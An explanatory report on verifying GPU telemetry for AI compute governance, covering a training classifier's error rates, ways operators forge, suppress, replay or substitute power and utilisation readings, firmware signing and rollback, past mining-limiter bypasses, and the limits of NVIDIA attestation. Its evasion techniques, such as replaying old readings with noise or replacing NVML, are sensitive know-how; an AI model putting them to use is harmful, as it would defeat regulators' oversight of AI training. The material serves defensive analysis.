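The classifier's error rates show how much forgery matters. In the whole-collection test, it flagged 98.90% of training as training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work (its false-positive rate). It therefore passed 1.10% of training and 96.94% of other work as "not training". A clean report (one of "not training") is 0.9694 / 0.0110 ≈ 88 times as likely if the chip was not training than if it was. This number is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the report was no evidence.

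Now suppose that a party that trains forges its readings with probability *q*, that forgeries always pass, and that a party that does not train never forges. A training chip can then produce a clean report either through forgery or through an ordinary miss:

P(clean report, if training) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.011

With *q* at 0.1, this comes to about 0.11, and the ratio drops from 88 to 8.8. Forgery also multiplies the rate of training reports by 1 − *q*, so the ratio for those reports falls from about 32 to 29. The table also shows the effect on a regulator who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chip was training.

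| Probability that a training party forges | Clean report favours "not training" by | Chance of training after a clean report | Report of training favours "training" by | Chance of training after that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 to 1 | 0.1% | 32 to 1 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 8.8 to 1 | 1.2% | 29 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 5.5% | 16 to 1 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 | 9.4% | 3.2 to 1 | 26% |

Forgery weakens a clean report far more than a report of training. If half of all cheaters forge, a clean report lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability of training only from 10% to 5.5%, while a report of training still raises it from 10% to 64%. Someone who wants to hide training has no reason to invent evidence of it, so a report of training comes either from a real training run or from a classifier error. Such reports lose value only because fewer guilty operators produce them. At a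 forgery rate of 0.9, a clean report would be close to worthless. Most reports of training would be false alarms about innocent operators, but a report of training would still justify an inspection.

Improving the classifier would hardly help, because even a perfect one could not raise the clean report's ratio above 1/*q*. When a tenth of cheaters forge, a perfect classifier would raise the ratio from 8.8 to 10, while preventing forgery would raise it to 88 with the existing classifier.

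Disguising a workload weakens the evidence about as much as forging readings does when the attacker knows the classifier well. With genuine readings and the fifth round's 42.6% detection rate, a clean report favours "not training" by only about 1.7 to 1, if the false-positive rate stays the same. This is slightly weaker evidence than when half of all cheaters forge their readings.

These ratios apply to a single half-minute window. Multiplying them over a day's windows would be wrong, because a classifier that misjudges a program once will probably misjudge it again a minute later. False positives also add up across a fleet. If 10,000 chips were all running permitted work, about 300 would be falsely flagged at any given moment. The regulator could lower that number by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

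The advantage of a report of training also depends on the rule. An operator that had to prove its chips were busy with a declared training run, for example to show that it had not secretly sold them, would have a reason to forge training readings. The clean report would then be the harder one to fake.

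## How can readings be falsified or replayed?

An operator who controls the host can give a verifier a false record in six ways, which work at different points between the chip and the verifier's database.

| What the operator does | Layer involved | Property it breaks | What the verifier sees | Defence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses readings | Agent or network | Completeness | A gap, or a chip that has gone quiet | Numbered records, and a rule on unexplained gaps |
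| Alters readings | Driver, NVML or agent | Integrity | Plausible figures that are wrong | A signature made on the chip |
| Invents readings | NVML or agent | Authenticity | A tidy record, perhaps with internal contradictions | A secret key in each chip, which software cannot copy |
| Replays old readings | Agent or database | Freshness | Genuine patterns with current times | A nonce signed together with the reading |
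| Substitutes another chip's readings | NVML or agent | Authenticity | Live, genuine readings under the wrong name | A separate key in each chip |
| Leaves chips out of the report | None, since no software reports them | Completeness | Nothing | Chip registries, inspections, site power meters |

These defences don't replace one another. A signature made on the chip would stop an operator from altering a reading, but it would not help when a chip never reports.

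Most falsification happens in host software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers bypassing that software by plugging an independent monitoring device into the server's PCIe slot. Even that device might receive false data, because its requests pass through several components that a sophisticated attacker could tamper with.

### Cutting off the readings

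Suppressing readings takes the least skill, since an operator can just stop the monitoring agent. Outsiders can sometimes suppress them too. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the company Lava found in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes a server's GPU readings at a network address for a monitoring database to collect. The exporter could also serve debugging pages at that address, and anyone who could reach them could send requests without logging in. Enough simultaneous requests would use up the exporter's memory and crash it, which cut off the readings.

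In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs, whose exporters were open to the internet. About a quarter also exposed the debugging pages. NVIDIA turned the pages off by default on 7 May, according to its *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* (2026), and followed with a security bulletin on 28 July. The flaw scores 8.2 out of 10 for severity. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, rates its effect on availability as high and on integrity as none, meaning an attacker could stop the readings but not change them.

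A verifier therefore can't tell from a gap in the log alone whether the operator, an outsider or a software fault caused it. A rule that presumes a violation whenever readings stop would sometimes punish an operator for someone else's attack. The rule could avoid this by requiring operators to keep their monitoring tools off the public internet, so that an exposed exporter is itself a breach.

All of the exposed servers also sent genuine readings unencrypted to anyone who requested them, although the exporter had supported encryption and logins since January 2024. The readings came with each GPU's model and unique identifier. Anyone who saved them now has recordings of other people's GPUs that are useful for a replay.

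### Readings that no chip produced

Monitoring software often lets engineers feed in test values to check that an alarm works before a chip overheats. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* documents this feature in DCGM. In one example, a tester injects a count of 99,999 PCIe replays (here, times the GPU's connection had to resend data). DCGM's health report then shows a warning for that GPU, with advice to reconnect the card, although nothing is wrong with the card. NVIDIA also lists power and temperature among the conditions testers can imitate this way.

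DCGM error injection is off by default. NVIDIA tells administrators to enable it only on an isolated test machine, because any program that can connect to DCGM could then change the values that monitoring agents receive. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Error Injection* includes no such setting and goes straight from starting DCGM to injecting an error. The setting protects an honest administrator from intruders and careless colleagues, but it doesn't protect a verifier from the administrator, who controls it. AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes a comparable tool that inserts false memory errors into the record of an otherwise healthy AMD GPU.

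Developers can also simulate the whole chip. NVIDIA's *Fake GPU Operator (Development / Testing)* explains how to make a machine without a GPU appear to contain eight H100s, so that a team can test cluster software without buying the hardware. Whoever installs the simulator chooses the model, number of chips and amount of memory. NVIDIA restricts it to non-production use.

A verifier who looked closely at the simulator's readings would notice that they were fake. *Fake GPU Operator*, a developer's notes from September 2025, shows the simulator's imitation of nvidia-smi listing an H100 with full memory and 100% utilisation that draws 11 watts, against a limit of 70. A real H100 can draw 700. Grafana's *GPU Simulation* lists utilisation and memory figures in the simulator's output for monitoring databases, but no power or temperature. The simulator only has to satisfy cluster software, though,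 and someone trying to deceive an inspector would take more care over the wattage.

### The fake GPUs on io.net

The best-documented case of large-scale faking occurred at io.net, a marketplace that rents out GPUs belonging to many owners. In April 2024, it was preparing to reward suppliers with its own cryptocurrency, so people could profit by registering GPUs they did not have. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in one surge, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

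io.net's public count of machines had recently stood at more than half a million. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net ran tests that reduced the number to 120,000 "verified" machines, then found that cheaters had passed these tests too. The final count was around 12,000 real, active GPUs. If all of these were among the 120,000, only about one in ten "verified" machines was real and active. The cheaters' methods included buying virtualised GPUs from people who sold them for the purpose, and using leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on io.net's public list.

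io.net spent several days blocking the fakes, and some genuine suppliers had to rejoin afterwards. According to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of community notes, staff also sent heavy computing jobs to machines they suspected and banned those that could not finish because they had no GPU. By July 2024, the company was running a regular service that made suppliers prove they could compute. Its status page, *Previous incidents* (2024), records four outages of that service between 25 July and 24 September, so the checks had gaps.

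Shadid's numbers need some caution because he was answering critics who accused io.net of exaggerating its size, and an attack by outsiders was a convenient explanation. The cheaters reported chips that did not exist, while an operator hiding training has real chips and reports innocent activity in place of the training. A heavy test job exposes a missing chip, but a chip that is secretly training can pause and complete the job. The incident more closely resembles the case of an operator that has illegally resold its chips and must convince the vendor that they are still in the building.

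### Borrowed and missing chips

An operator with two GPUs can train on one and run inference on the other, then report the inference GPU's readings for both. These readings are genuine and current, so neither a classifier nor an accurate clock would reveal the substitution.

If each chip signed its own readings, the verifier would see signatures from one chip where it expected two. Without signatures, slight physical differences might help distinguish the chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a program that measures how long each of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. The resulting table of delays serves as a fingerprint that a customer can compare with an earlier one. This helps a tenant who suspects that the cloud provider has swapped the chip, but it is less useful to a regulator, because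 the operator's host decides which GPU runs the program and could always pick the one with the expected fingerprint.

Chips that the operator never declared are a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which aims to give verifiers raw evidence of how declared clusters are used, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

### Monday's readings on Tuesday

Suppose a GPU serves a chatbot all Monday, and the agent on its host records the nine NVML readings once a second. The day's 777,600 numbers fit in about 3 megabytes. On Tuesday, the operator trains a model on the same GPU at full speed, while the host sends the regulator Monday's numbers with Tuesday's timestamps.

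Encryption does not expose the replay, because the operator's own host does the encrypting and can encrypt old numbers as easily as new ones.

Timestamps fail for a similar reason, because the host writes them. The regulator could instead record when each batch arrives and reject late ones. The host would then have to send a batch every minute on Tuesday, but it could still fill those batches with Monday's figures.

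Statistical checks do better if the regulator keeps old records. If the operator reported honestly on Monday, the regulator already has the original. Power readings fluctuate from second to second, so long exact repeats almost never happen by chance. Even if two honest days had the same wattage in one second out of four, and each second were independent, the chance of a full minute matching would be 1 in 4^60, or about 1 in 10^36. Adding random noise to the copy would defeat a search for exact matches but not a test of correlation. If Monday's power varied with a standard deviation of 50 watts and the operator added noise of 5 watts, the copy would still have a correlation of about 0.995 with the original.

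The operator can avoid detection by replaying recordings that the regulator has never received, perhaps from before monitoring began or from an undeclared chip. But the supply of these recordings is limited. If the regulator compares each new record with every earlier one from every chip, the operator needs a fresh chip-day of genuine inference for each chip-day of hidden training, or must invent data. This comparison is practical because ten thousand chips produce only about 7.8 billion numbers, or 31 gigabytes, a day.

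The energy counter offers another check. It only goes up while the driver is running, so Monday's values replayed on Tuesday would look wrong unless the operator added a constant to them. The counter on the chip would still record the real consumption. If the replayed inference averaged 400 watts and the training averaged 650, the reported total would be 6 kilowatt-hours too low after a full day. The regulator could discover the gap only by reading the counter through a route the host doesn't control, or by metering the electricity from outside.

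The standard defence against replay is a nonce, a fresh random number that the regulator sends and that the signed reply must contain. Whether it works depends on which component signs. If the agent on the host holds the signing key, the host can sign Monday's readings together with Tuesday's nonce, and the signature will be valid.

A signature from the GPU does not prevent replay if it covers only the nonce and the chip's identity. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already produce signed reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the signing key derives from a secret built into the chip and that the report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. A valid report on Tuesday would show that the real chip was present and responding, but the host could still send Monday's readings with it because the signature would not cover them.

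The replay fails when the component that takes the measurement signs the reading and the nonce together, with a key that the host cannot use. Monday's readings then carry Monday's nonces, and the operator cannot sign them again with new ones. Rahman and Tajdari list this joint signature among their requirements for a real system, along with a signing key rooted in the hardware. The component must also take its values directly from the sensor, since one that signs whatever the host gives it would be no better than the agent. The signatures must cover the whole day's readings, because if the chip signed only one each midnight, the operator could replay the other 86,399.

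### Does it help to check many signals?

Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that no hardening of a classifier can detect false readings, which is strictly true of an exact replay. A classifier will flag replayed inference exactly as often as it wrongly flags honest inference, so any adjustment that catches more replays also raises false alarms by the same amount. They add the condition that the operator must accept some loss of performance. That applies to disguised jobs, but a replay leaves the training job untouched. They give no example of an operator using the method to hide training.

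The main reply is that it is hard to fake many signals so that they stay consistent with each other. A chip that works harder draws more power and warms up some seconds later, and its clock may slow as it approaches its power limit. If an operator lowers only the reported wattage, it may no longer match the temperature. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier already uses some of these relationships, such as how power and memory activity move together. They also argue that if the device, the cluster and the whole building are all monitored, a cheater would have to evade every monitor at once.

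This reply works against crude forgery, like the simulated H100 that runs at full load on 11 watts. It does little against a replay, because a real chip produced all nine readings together, so they already agree. Good invented data may also pass, because an operator can record unlimited genuine readings from its own GPUs, use them to build a realistic generator, and test the output on a copy of the classifier before sending anything. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, attackers used a copy of the classifier to steer training jobs as they ran, which is harder than rewriting a file of numbers.

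The number of independent routes matters more than the number of signals. All nine NVML readings pass through one library on the host, so an operator who replaces it can change all nine. In a funding proposal on Manifund for his next project, Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's libraries, and in any operating system that runs beside the workload, could let a cheater pass off training as inference. The budget covers a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe, all of which measure the GPUs from outside.

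Unpredictable challenges also make prepared answers useless. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al.) proposes sending the GPU random puzzles, such as multiplying large matrices generated from a fresh random number, and timing the replies. A replayed answer will be wrong, and a late one suggests that the chip is busy with something else or that another machine is doing the work. The paper presents the timings as rough indicators, not proof. The hash-based puzzles also use considerable power. An operator could keep one idle GPU to answer for the others, so a verifier would have to challenge every declared chip at the same moment.

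## What does firmware signing guarantee?

NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware to prevent operators from changing the code that produces telemetry readings. Its GPUs do not yet sign the readings themselves, so an operator can still rewrite them on the host. If the GPUs did sign them, a determined operator would instead try to change the firmware so that the chip signed false figures, which firmware signing is meant to prevent.

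### How a chip checks its own code

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The signer first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. For the firmware that starts the H100's system processor, NVIDIA uses a 384-bit hash and a 3,072-bit RSA key, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

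An RSA public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. Leaving aside the padding that real systems add to the hash *h*, the signature is

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone with the public key can compute *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives back *h*, and compare it with a hash they calculate from the file. A match means that the holder of *d* signed exactly this file. Nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from a public key of this size.

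The check is useless if the machine's owner can change the program that performs it. Chip designers therefore start from a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on without verifying. In secure boot, as MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mjolnir*, the chip first runs code that the factory fixed in read-only memory (ROM). That code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, using a public key in the ROM or in fuses (tiny links that can be burned but not restored). Each piece of firmware then checks the next.

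### What an H100 checks

The root of trust in H100 and Blackwell GPUs is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor that boots from its own ROM as soon as the GPU powers on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that some boards also have an external Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware a second time.

When the driver loads, it sends the FSP a message with the location, hash and signature of the next piece of firmware, along with a public key. The FSP checks the signature and starts that firmware, which checks and starts the main program on the GPU System Processor (GSP). Because the driver supplies the public key, the chip must also confirm that the key is NVIDIA's. Otherwise an operator could sign altered firmware with their own key.

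If the check fails, the FSP returns an error and does not start the firmware. The GSP manages the GPU's start-up and resources, so the card is unusable until the operator loads genuine firmware. The error goes to the driver on the operator's host, so a verifier does not learn of the attempt. After a successful start, hardware blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

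| Code | What checks it before it runs | Can the operator use an altered copy? |
|---|---|---|
| FSP's boot code | Nothing, because it is the root of trust | No, the factory fixed it in the chip |
| FSP firmware | FSP's boot code, plus the Microchip controller if present | Not without a flaw in the check |
| First firmware on the GSP | FSP | Not without a flaw in the check |
| Main program on the GSP | First firmware on the GSP | Not without a flaw in the check |
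| Kernel driver | The host's operating system, if the operator requires it | Yes |
| NVML | Nothing on the GPU | Yes |

The previous Ampere generation, which includes the A100, uses a longer chain. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, signed code in the VBIOS, the card's built-in start-up firmware, checks the firmware of the GPU's other small processors, including the one for power management. In contrast, *FAARM* (2025) found that the host loads the control firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs without any signature check, so an attacker who controls the host could load malicious firmware.

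### Old firmware with a valid signature

When NVIDIA fixes a flaw in its firmware, the flawed version still has a valid signature. An operator who kept a copy could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. This is called a rollback attack. If NVIDIA one day released firmware that signed its readings, an operator could likewise reinstall an earlier version that doesn't sign them, because it would still pass the signature check.

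The usual defence is a minimum version number that can only go up. NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* explains that, in the company's car computers, a fuse records the oldest acceptable version and the chip stops older software during start-up. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* describes a similar restriction for boards of eight H100s. For customers who use the confidential computing features, going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported", which could mean that the hardware blocks the older version or only that NVIDIA won't help if it fails.

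The chip usually raises its minimum firmware version only when it runs a newer release, so an operator can keep flawed firmware by never updating. Vendors can also forget to retire old versions. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 Microsoft-signed bootloaders (programs that start an operating system) with decade-old flaws that still let attackers bypass the host's secure boot.

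### What the signature leaves out

Even if the H100 that produced the 310-watt reading ran only genuine firmware, an operator who has replaced NVML can still report 200 watts to the regulator while every signature check on the chip succeeds.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can produce signed reports about their firmware, but these reports do not close this gap. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the process does not check the kernel driver directly.

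The firmware signature does not cover the chip's settings. Software can use the FSP to read and change options such as memory error correction, the NVLink configuration and confidential computing mode without changing the firmware, so two GPUs with identical signed firmware can behave differently.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* goes further and states that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters despite the signed firmware. Resetting is easy to confirm, since NVML's energy counter starts over when the driver is reloaded.

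### Stolen certificates and swapped firmware

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. It threatened to publish what it had stolen unless the company removed the cryptocurrency mining limits on its RTX 30 gaming cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The leaked data included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers and programs. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that criminals then used them to make malware look genuine.

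Both certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with one of them because Microsoft had made an exception in 2015 for drivers with older certificates, so that old devices would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* pointed out that blocking the stolen certificates could also disable some genuine NVIDIA drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described the NVIDIA certificate as revoked, and noted that revocation happens only after somebody notices the malware and alerts Microsoft. These certificates were for Windows software, and GPUs check their firmware against separate keys, so this leak alone would not have let anyone run altered firmware on a GPU.

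Consumer cards have had weaker firmware protection. In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released tools for replacing the VBIOS on NVIDIA's GeForce cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), the tools bypassed the signature check on cards up to the RTX 20 series, so owners could edit the firmware and raise the power limit. On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, owners could install only unmodified firmware, but this included versions meant for other manufacturers' cards with higher power limits, so a valid signature did not guarantee that the firmware was the right one for the card.

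### The mining limiter

In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In response, NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the RTX 3060's drivers would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut its speed by about half. This limiter is the closest precedent for a training detector built into a GPU, because it was a workload classifier in vendor-signed code on hardware owned by the people it was meant to stop. NVIDIA spokesman Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, chip and firmware prevented its removal, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

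The detector recognised only Ethereum, and other coins still ran at full speed, Tom's Hardware reported in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. In March 2021, NVIDIA released a test driver that lacked part of the limiter's code. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card ran it because it was a genuine NVIDIA driver with a valid signature and no expiry date. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, so owners could keep using it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly ran Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked. NVIDIA soon restored the limiter in new drivers, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

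Mining-software developers took longer, about a year, to bypass the limiter completely without NVIDIA's help, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported in May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that the software company NiceHash then brought two cards with a revised limiter to about 90% of their full mining speed. NiceHash said that every RTX 30 card was then fully or 90% unlocked. Its program required a recent NVIDIA driver, which suggests that it got past the detector without forging a signature. NVIDIA dropped the limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed on a related coin from 75 to more than 103 million hashes a second.

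Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit, so people defeated the limiter for far less than a frontier training run is worth. Miners did have two advantages over an AI developer trying to fool a regulator's private classifier. They could see at once whether a bypass worked, because their mining sped up, and they could share it openly instead of working in secret. NVIDIA sold a card whether or not the limiter worked, and it would have the same mixed incentive with a training detector.

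### Firmware findings from 2025 and 2026

Owners have continued to remove limits that NVIDIA put in its products. *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* (Tom's Hardware) reports a firmware exploit that removed a half-speed limit on AI calculations and doubled the RTX 4090's peak rate. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a conference in September 2026, describes a similar exploit that unlocked 200 trillion operations a second and 64 gigabytes of memory on the CMP 170HX, a mining card with an A100-class chip. An inspector who relied on either card's specifications would have underestimated what it could do.

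GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw outside the GPU, in the management controller on NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 boards. Someone with administrator access to the server's baseboard management controller could also take over the board's controller, and might then run code on it and alter data. Operators normally have that access, so the flaw makes readings that bypass the host's operating system less trustworthy. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) lists a flaw, with a severity of 8.2 out of 10, in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer.

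Secure boot does not check for errors that arise while the GPU is running. Computer scientists in Toronto showed that an attacker could corrupt the tables a GPU uses to track its memory and then take control of the whole computer (University of Toronto, *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*). In August 2026, a related attack called GPUThor defeated the error correction on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and gained full administrator rights on the host (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Neither attack has to break a signature. A tenant who gains control of the host this way can change its telemetry readings, which cloud providers otherwise have good reason to trust.

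### Who holds the signing key?

Only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs, and outsiders cannot read the source code. A mistake like the one in the 2021 driver, a stolen key or a government order could therefore produce a release that misreports power and still passes every check. NVIDIA is subject to US law, so a Chinese operator or treaty negotiator who accepted its signature as proof would also have to trust the US government not to interfere.

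Giving the signing keys to the chip's owner would be worse. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), a study of the security processor in AMD's server chips, explains that the processor's firmware must come from AMD because the customer may not trust the machine's owner. A verifier has the same reason to distrust an operator.

Open firmware could reduce how much both sides of an agreement have to trust the manufacturer. MacDonald and colleagues studied three open-source projects, including Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan, which Google's Chromebooks use. With code like this, both sides could read the source, compile it themselves and compare the result with the signed file. A chip could also require a signature from each side before running new firmware. Requiring both signatures would probably take new chips, since the manufacturer fixes the root of trust in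 the hardware, and both sides would need evidence that the finished chip matched the published design.

Joint review would still miss bugs. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents to search the three projects, and the maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs. In a separate test on Caliptra's core firmware, the system found only 17 of 34 known bugs, even with the strongest model. Software updates can fix bugs in firmware, but a flaw in the ROM or the hardware design stays in every chip already made. Sharing source code also creates a new problem for a treaty, because either side could find a flaw, keep it secret and use it.

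## What does GPU attestation prove about a reading?

The checks that keep altered firmware off a GPU happen inside the operator's server, where a regulator cannot see them. With remote attestation, the GPU signs a statement about its identity and the code and settings it is running, and someone outside checks the signature. The signed statement contains no power reading, and the host's log is still unsigned, so a regulator should not accept a logged figure of 310 watts just because the GPU passes attestation.

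### The vocabulary of attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles that most attestation schemes share. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. The *attester* is a device that makes claims about itself, called *evidence*. The *verifier* checks the evidence, partly by comparing it with *reference values*, the results that a device in its intended state should produce. The *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For example, a bank might refuse to do business with a computer that is not in a known good state. As with log lines, *freshness* means that the evidence is not a recording.

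"Evidence" has a narrower meaning in attestation than in AI governance. To a regulator, it is anything that bears on whether an operator broke a rule, such as a log, an electricity bill or a former employee's account. RFC 9334 uses the word only for what a device reports about itself, so an attestation report can be valid evidence in that sense and have no bearing on whether the chip was training. In RFC 9334's terms, a regulator is usually the relying party rather than the verifier, because NVIDIA's own service normally does the verifying.

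Birkholz and colleagues separate the part of a device that collects and signs claims from the part that the claims describe. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many computers, does not gather information itself, so they count whatever component feeds it values as part of the signing side, needing the same trust. A host that passed wattages to a signing chip would therefore be on the signing side too. On an H100, processors inside the GPU take and sign the measurements in an attestation report, which is why the operator cannot forge one.

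### One attestation, step by step

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip and destroys all other copies (Nertney 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. At each full reset, the chip derives a second key, the attestation key, from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The factory key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

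To request a report, the relying party's software generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the server that holds the GPU. The request goes through NVML and the kernel driver to the chip, which puts the nonce in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. There are too many possible nonces for an operator to collect signed reports in advance. The report returns through NVML, which an operator can replace to falsify a wattage, but any change to the report breaks the signature.

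NVIDIA's software normally generates the nonce. A regulator would need to generate its own, because an operator who chose the nonce could obtain the report days before handing it over. NVIDIA's service rejects a nonce that the same device has already used, but Nertney notes that it stores each one for only 24 hours and only within a single server instance.

The verifier next checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. Because the host running the driver may be hostile, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy. It also checks with NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

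The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one measured component. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the matching Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), signed files of reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds each release. If a record doesn't match its reference value, the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service does these checks online and returns the result as a signed token, which the relying party can store or pass on. Verification can also be done locally, but it still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation data. NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its attestation services. That may not bother a cloud company, but a Chinese data centre that used these services under an AI treaty would be giving an American firm a running inventory of its chips.

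NVIDIA introduced these features with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and now also offers attestation on the newer Vera Rubin generation. Intel's Trust Authority service, which also handles GPU reports, supports Hopper and Blackwell chips (Intel, 2026). Intel's software for the C programming language requires the GPU to be in confidential computing mode, a setting that encrypts a customer's work and isolates it from the host. NVIDIA's own attestation software also supports GPUs outside that mode.

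### What the signed fields contain

NVIDIA's attestation report has no measurement type for power, utilisation or any other activity. It uses the measurements message from version 1.1 of the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, a standard for authenticating devices from DMTF, an industry body that writes hardware management standards. The signature covers the request, including its nonce, and the whole reply. Each measurement can describe one of five things: permanent code in ROM, updatable firmware, the hardware's configuration (such as whether debugging is on), the firmware's configuration, or a list of the other measurements. The specification reserves all other type codes.

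The "Runtime / Dynamic States" entry in NVIDIA's list of what it measures must refer to settings that should be the same on every properly configured GPU, rather than to readings such as power draw. The verifier compares these states with reference values that NVIDIA fixed when it built the software. NVIDIA could not have fixed a correct value for power draw in advance, since a healthy chip can draw 100 watts or 700.

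The result a relying party receives is just as limited. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field, and the table groups the fields in the latest version.

| Field in the result | What a regulator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Hardware model and unique identity | Which chip signed the report |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which releases the chip was using |
| Measurement result | Whether the measured code and settings match NVIDIA's reference values |
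| Secure boot and debug status | Whether the chip checks its firmware, and whether debugging access is open |
| Nonce, and whether it matches | Whether the chip signed the report after receiving the request |
| Certificate and manifest checks | Whether the keys and reference values come from NVIDIA and remain valid |
| Connections to NVSwitch chips (optional) | Which switches link this GPU to others |
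| Power, utilisation, memory use, temperature, clocks, PCIe traffic | Nothing, because there are no such fields |

A chip training a model and a chip serving a chatbot will produce the same attestation measurements if their firmware and settings are the same, so both will pass. A pass is equally likely whether or not the chip is training, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1.

Attestation also provides no evidence about the host software that handled the reading. A developer in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver for another purpose and found that attestation still passed. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover only the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. A host whose driver falsified the wattage would therefore pass too.

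A GPU can fail attestation because of a repair. Some H100-type GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. NVIDIA has warned that this changes the chip's measurements, and that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change and fail the GPU's attestation. This confirms that the report covers the hardware's physical configuration. It also means that a regulator who treated every failure as tampering would wrongly accuse some operators whose chips had only been repaired.

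Outsiders can't see exactly what each of the 64 records covers, since the manifests label them by number. NVIDIA discloses more about some other products. Its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements for the ConnectX-9 network card. The first is the firmware's version number, given as a plain value instead of a hash.

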